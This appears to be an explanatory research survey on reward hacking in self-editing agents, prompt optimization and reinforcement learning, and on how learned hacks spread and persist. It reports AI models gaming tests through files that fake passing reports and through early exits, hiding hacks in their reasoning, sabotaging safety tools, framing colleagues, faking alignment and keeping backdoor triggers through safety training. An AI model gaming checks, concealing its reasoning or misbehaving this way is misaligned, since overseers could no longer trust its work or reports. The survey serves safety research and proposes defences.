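According to this 2026 survey, Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on software problems. Reviewers of such an agent have no final version to inspect before deployment.

Limiting each edit doesn't limit how much a prompt changes over many iterations. Wahi's system normally allows two changed instructions and one new example per iteration. Five iterations can change up to ten instructions, and a year of daily iterations could make up to 730 instruction changes. The prompt also becomes harder to review as it grows. The Terminal-Bench agent's prompt reached 195 lines after 400 rollouts.

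A cap on how much behaviour may change per round has the same weakness. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of answers and each round of editing doubles its odds. Each round moves the model at most 0.06 nats from the previous version, but the exploit appears in 3% of answers after 5 rounds, 51% after 10 and 97% after 15. By then the model is 6.6 nats from the original, although 15 rounds of 0.06 nats add up to only 0.9.

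The total is so large because the KL divergence over several steps can exceed the sum of the divergences at each step. A self-editing agent builds on its previous version at each step, as reinforcement learning does, so its drift over a long run may resemble that of reinforcement learning more than that of best-of-n selection. A developer can detect this drift by comparing each version with the original on a fixed set of questions.

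Small losses of quality can accumulate too. Wahi's system keeps an edit if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall. Suppose an edit breaks 1% of the cases that the agent used to handle correctly. If the agent passes 17 training cases, the edit has an 84% chance of breaking none of them, in which case the system keeps it. After fifty such edits, the agent would handle only about 60% of the cases it originally got right. A rising score from an exploit could hide this decline, which isn't itself reward hacking.

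A long-running agent also has more opportunities to change something the evaluator depends on. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the rule for selecting parents outside the agents' control. They suggest letting future agents edit these parts too, which would let an agent influence how the system chooses among its descendants. Developers can reduce the risk by also preventing agents from changing the tests and the logs that the evaluator reads.

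### When the search is no longer small

For some failures, the number of iterations and candidates hardly matters. A single wrong label made Wahi's optimizer delete correct rules, and just five rounds of feedback inflated GPT-3.5's essay scores. Small searches protect better against exploits that feedback doesn't reveal and that a proposer rarely writes.

That protection depends on how many candidates the system generates over its lifetime, not in one run. Suppose the company with the confident judge runs a new search every night, with 20 candidates based on the previous winner. If one proposal in 1,000 contains a particular exploit and the judge always ranks it first, each night's search has a 2% chance of selecting it. The chance that at least one search has selected it reaches 50% after 35 nights and exceeds 99.9% within a year. Every later search then starts from a prompt that contains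 the exploit.

The compute needed for testing also keeps many searches small. In Wahi's run on the 100-case suite, diagnosing failures, writing the edit and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests took about 45 million. The company could generate 3,000 more proposals with the tokens needed for one more round of testing. Tests that used less compute would therefore make much larger searches practical. The Darwin Gödel Machine already reduces testing by trying each new agent on 10 tasks first and testing only the promising ones on larger sets.

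Tests that save time and compute often do so by checking less behaviour. A short script or a three-task check, for example, makes it practical to score thousands of candidates. If a developer uses the savings to run a longer search against the same narrow test, the search may find exploits that a shorter one would have missed.

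## How far a learned hack spreads and how easily it is removed

A hack can be frequent and damaging on one task without affecting the model's other tasks. Reinforcement learning changes weights that the model uses for every task, so a hack learned on one task may appear in others. A prompt affects only the conversations that contain it, and a developer can delete it in minutes. Hacks learned through prompt optimization should therefore spread less and be easier to remove, unless they persist outside the prompt.

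### Misbehaviour beyond the training task

The best-known evidence that a trained hack can spread comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through extra training on synthetic documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in Anthropic's programming environments, where the cheats worked.

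The model learned to cheat pervasively and, according to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*, also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and pretended to be aligned. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations.

The tests measured both actions and reasoning. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when the researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. CyberScoop describes a case in which a hacking group offered to free the model from its constraints if it installed a backdoor. The model didn't install one, so it would have passed a test of actions alone, but it reasoned that it might miss a chance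 to escape its safety training by refusing.

After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in ordinary chat but remained misaligned on programming tasks. "Inoculation prompting" worked better. This method tells the model in the prompt during reinforcement learning that hacking is acceptable in this environment. The model still learned to hack, but it showed much less of the other misbehaviour. Prompts that strictly prohibited hacking increased that misbehaviour. One explanation is that a model that hacks with permission has no reason to associate hacking with being deceptive or malicious.

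Hacking can spread this way without reinforcement learning. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on written demonstrations of low-stakes hacks. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the models then used new hacks in new environments and in some cases also misbehaved more broadly.

### Attempts to replicate the result

Independent researchers have since reproduced the hacking reliably, but not always the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could earn the reward only by cheating. Within 24 training steps, the runs that learned to hack were hacking nearly 100% of the time.

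These models became more misaligned, while models that never learned to hack did not. With inoculation prompts, the hacking models had about the same misalignment score as models that had never hacked. The score averages ten measures, including tests of whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or fabricate evidence against a human trader.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Before reinforcement learning, the model expressed this view consistently, even when challenged. After learning to hack, however, it was more misaligned than models without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across the five ordinary hacking runs. We therefore can't tell from a model's stated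 approval of hacking how learning to hack will affect it.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, got less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained open-weight models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses in some of the runs that learned to hack. The "open questions" come from the original study of emergent misalignment, and the last column averages six tests, three of which are not shown.

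| Model | How it learned about the hacks | Open questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 1.3 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 1.2 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 2.1 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 2.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 3.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |

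The first Olmo 7B run has the highest average misalignment score, but 84% of its total comes from one test, framing a colleague, so "broad" misalignment may be too strong a term. The increase in that run is also uncertain, because an Olmo 7B model trained without any opportunity to hack also became slightly more misaligned. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, showed hardly any increase in misalignment after learning to hack from a prompt.

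The scores in the two replications aren't comparable. Golechha and colleagues counted a response as misaligned only if it showed something like clear malice, power-seeking or deliberate harm. Jose and Stastny's average includes ratings for behaviour that is merely disappointing or needs attention, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean 30% of responses were malicious.

The replications also disagree about inoculation prompts. In the UK experiment, models trained with such prompts had the highest rates on two tests. But the experiment had only one run for each of six wordings, and Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that low rates and wide error bars make these results hard to interpret. Anthropic notes that it is hard to predict which wording will work and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

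A hack learned through reinforcement learning sometimes spreads well beyond its original task. How far it spreads seems to depend on the model and on how the hack is presented during training.

### Spread through the context

Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without changing the model's weights. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites a study by Afonin and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, which found that narrow examples in a model's context can make it broadly misaligned. The effect should end once the examples are removed from the context.

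Unlike a set of bad examples, an optimized prompt usually gives instructions, which may be mixed with useful advice. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll measured how often their optimized prompts caused hacking in the settings GEPA had written them for. They don't report whether those prompts also caused misbehaviour on unrelated questions.

A prompt that makes a model hack one task may or may not make it misbehave on others. An explicit instruction to follow the hints in an exam might limit this spread, as an inoculation prompt does, because it gives the model an innocent reason to follow them. The sycophancy prompt, which told the model to confirm the delusions of trusting users, might instead lead it to deceive people in other situations. Researchers could check by running the same misalignment tests on one model with the starting prompt, the hacking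 prompt and a sanitized version. If they also trained that model with reinforcement learning on the same flawed reward, they could compare how far the hack spreads under each method.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about how a hack spreads from one coding task to another. The researchers first trained small open-weight models to hack. One mostly added a file that made failing tests appear as passes, and another mostly ended the test program early with a success signal. The researchers then showed other models 3, 5 or 10 of these models' submissions as references for new tasks. They counted a new submission as a hack only if it contained a known cheat, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check.

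| Model shown the references | File that alters test reports: 3 references | 10 references | Early exit: 3 references | 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 8.0% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.0% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 21.4% | 14.7% |

Three examples were enough to make Gemini 3.1 Pro hack in more than two-thirds of its submissions. The altered test reports spread more easily, probably because the file looks like ordinary testing code that a programmer might reuse. Most of the open-weight models hardly ever copied either hack, and some may not have understood the hacks well enough to do so. GPT-5.5 also had a low rate, but it is capable enough that this may reflect better alignment.

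A prompt optimizer might collect examples like these references, because they had all passed the flawed tests and an optimizer that selects successful examples for a prompt would use the same criterion. The experiment doesn't include such an optimizer, but it shows how much effect a few high-scoring examples could have.

The hack could also persist without the agent that introduced it. In another experiment, each coder's passing submissions became the references for the next coder, and only the first coder saw work from the hacking agent. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions gradually diluted the hacks. On difficult tasks, several chains kept hacking, and in one, Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more often as the chain continued. Its code comments also justified the hack more often and more persuasively.

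A simple calculation explains why difficulty matters. Suppose a small share x of the shared submissions are hacks, and each coder sees k of them. The chance of seeing a hack is about k·x. Let θ be the chance that a coder copies a hack after seeing one, and u the chance that it solves the task honestly without seeing one. The share of hacks among the next round's passing submissions is then about

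x · kθ/u.

Hacks become more common if the number of references (k) times the chance of copying (θ) is greater than the fraction of tasks that coders solve (u). With five references and a 5% chance of copying, the share of hacks falls by more than two-thirds each round if coders solve 80% of tasks, but grows to 2.5 times its previous size if they solve only 10%. Making the tasks harder can therefore cause a hack to spread when it would otherwise have died out, even if the models are no more willing to cheat.

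### Deleting a line and undoing training

A prompt's greatest safety advantage is that a developer can keep old versions, compare them and restore one immediately. Wahi contrasts this with trained weights, which a developer can inspect but not easily interpret. Deleting only the suspicious text from an optimized prompt can preserve its useful parts, although the harmless-looking text that remains sometimes still causes hacking.

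An exploit that is easy to remove can still do more damage than one that is hard to remove, if it affects more answers before anyone notices it. Suppose the company with the confident judge answers 1,000 questions a day. An exploit in its prompt affects every answer, and the company deletes it within an hour of noticing it. An exploit in the weights affects 5% of answers and takes 30 days to remove. If the company takes 60 days to notice either one, the prompt exploit affects about 60,000 answers, while the trained exploit affects 4,500 over the 90 days before it is removed.

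However, trained hacks can be harder to notice. Hu and colleagues found that their two hacking Qwen models hid the hack in their written reasoning or presented it as legitimate about 30% of the time, and the Llama and Gemma models did so nearly every time, though the training did not reward concealment. Golechha and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty left the hacking rate of one Olmo model about the same but made its reasoning less faithful to what it did. This result comes from only a few runs, but it suggests that a KL penalty may make hacking harder to detect without preventing it.

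Once developers have found a trained hack, they can restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the model learned it, if they have one. This is nearly as quick as restoring a prompt, but it also discards everything useful the model learned afterwards, which may be weeks of training. Developers can't remove just the hack from the weights the way they could delete one line from a prompt.

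The alternative is to train the unwanted behaviour away, but this can appear to work when it hasn't. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes these models misaligned in other areas. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the original coding data.

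Mixing good and bad examples in the same training run had a similar effect. With 20% insecure code in the data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned when the prompt asked for answers as Python strings. Without that request, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, even with up to 90% insecure code.

The cue can be an everyday topic. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

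These experiments used insecure code and poisoned recipes instead of reward hacks, so the rates may not apply to a model that learned to exploit a judge. But MacDiarmid and colleagues observed the same pattern after training on human feedback, with models behaving well in chat and misbehaving in coding. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave when they saw a trigger. That behaviour could survive further safety training, and training on adversarial examples sometimes made the models better at recognizing the trigger and hiding what they had learned.

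Inoculation prompting, which developers use during training, can also leave triggers. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even when they had the opposite meaning. The effect was generally weaker, but still present, when models learned from their own outputs.

Restoring the old prompt or checkpoint doesn't undo what the system has already produced, so other agents can keep using a hack if they have copied it into shared code or memory. Hu and colleagues had the coder or a separate model review the code, which reduced the number of hacks in the final output, but the separate reviewer also rejected some genuine solutions.

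### When prompted answers become training data

The differences between a prompt hack and a trained hack can disappear if a company trains a model on answers produced under an optimized prompt. This is a form of distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs, or its own outputs under a different prompt. Companies may want to do this to save computation, because a model must process a long prompt every time it is used. One reader of Biddulph and Carroll's post suggested distilling sanitized prompts into the weights for this reason.

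Suppose the company collects answers written under the instruction "State your answer with certainty." It then removes the instruction from the records and trains the model to give the same answers to the questions alone. If the training works perfectly, the model behaves the same without the instruction as it did with it. In the earlier example where the model originally sounded certain half the time, it has moved the same 0.69 nats from its starting point, but the change is now in the weights, so deleting the instruction no longer has any effect.

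Filtering the answers by score can make this worse. Suppose only half of the answers under another prompt contain an exploit, and the company generates four answers to each question and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If the judge always scores answers with the exploit above those without it, about 94% of the training examples will contain the exploit. The trained model could then use it more often than the prompted model did.

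*Countdown-Code*, which studies how reward hacking starts and grows, recommends filtering training examples by true reward. This works well when a hack replaces the real task, as when a model edits the file that checks its answers. It works less well when the hack only changes the model's style. For example, if a model has learned to always sound certain and a company keeps only its correct answers for training, those answers will still sound certain. A model trained on them will learn to sound certain even when it is wrong.

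Removing the prompt from the training records may also affect how far the hack spreads. An instruction that openly tells the model to hack could work like an inoculation prompt if it stays in the training data, though similar prompts might later trigger misbehaviour. If the company removes the instruction, the model trains on unexplained examples of hacking, much like the demonstrations in *School of Reward Hacks*. Companies usually use distillation to remove the prompt, so the second case is more likely.

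A small experiment by McKee-Reid and colleagues is an example of this kind of transfer, although it used reflection rather than an optimized prompt. GPT-4o-mini rewrote its reward function only after training on attempts that came from reflection.

The transfer does not always happen. The two Qwen models in *Countdown-Code* almost stopped hacking without the line about the loophole. A company that distils an optimized prompt can check for transfer by testing the trained model without the prompt, using an independent measure of quality. If it also records which prompt produced each training example and later finds an exploit in one of those prompts, it can retrain from the last clean checkpoint without the affected examples.
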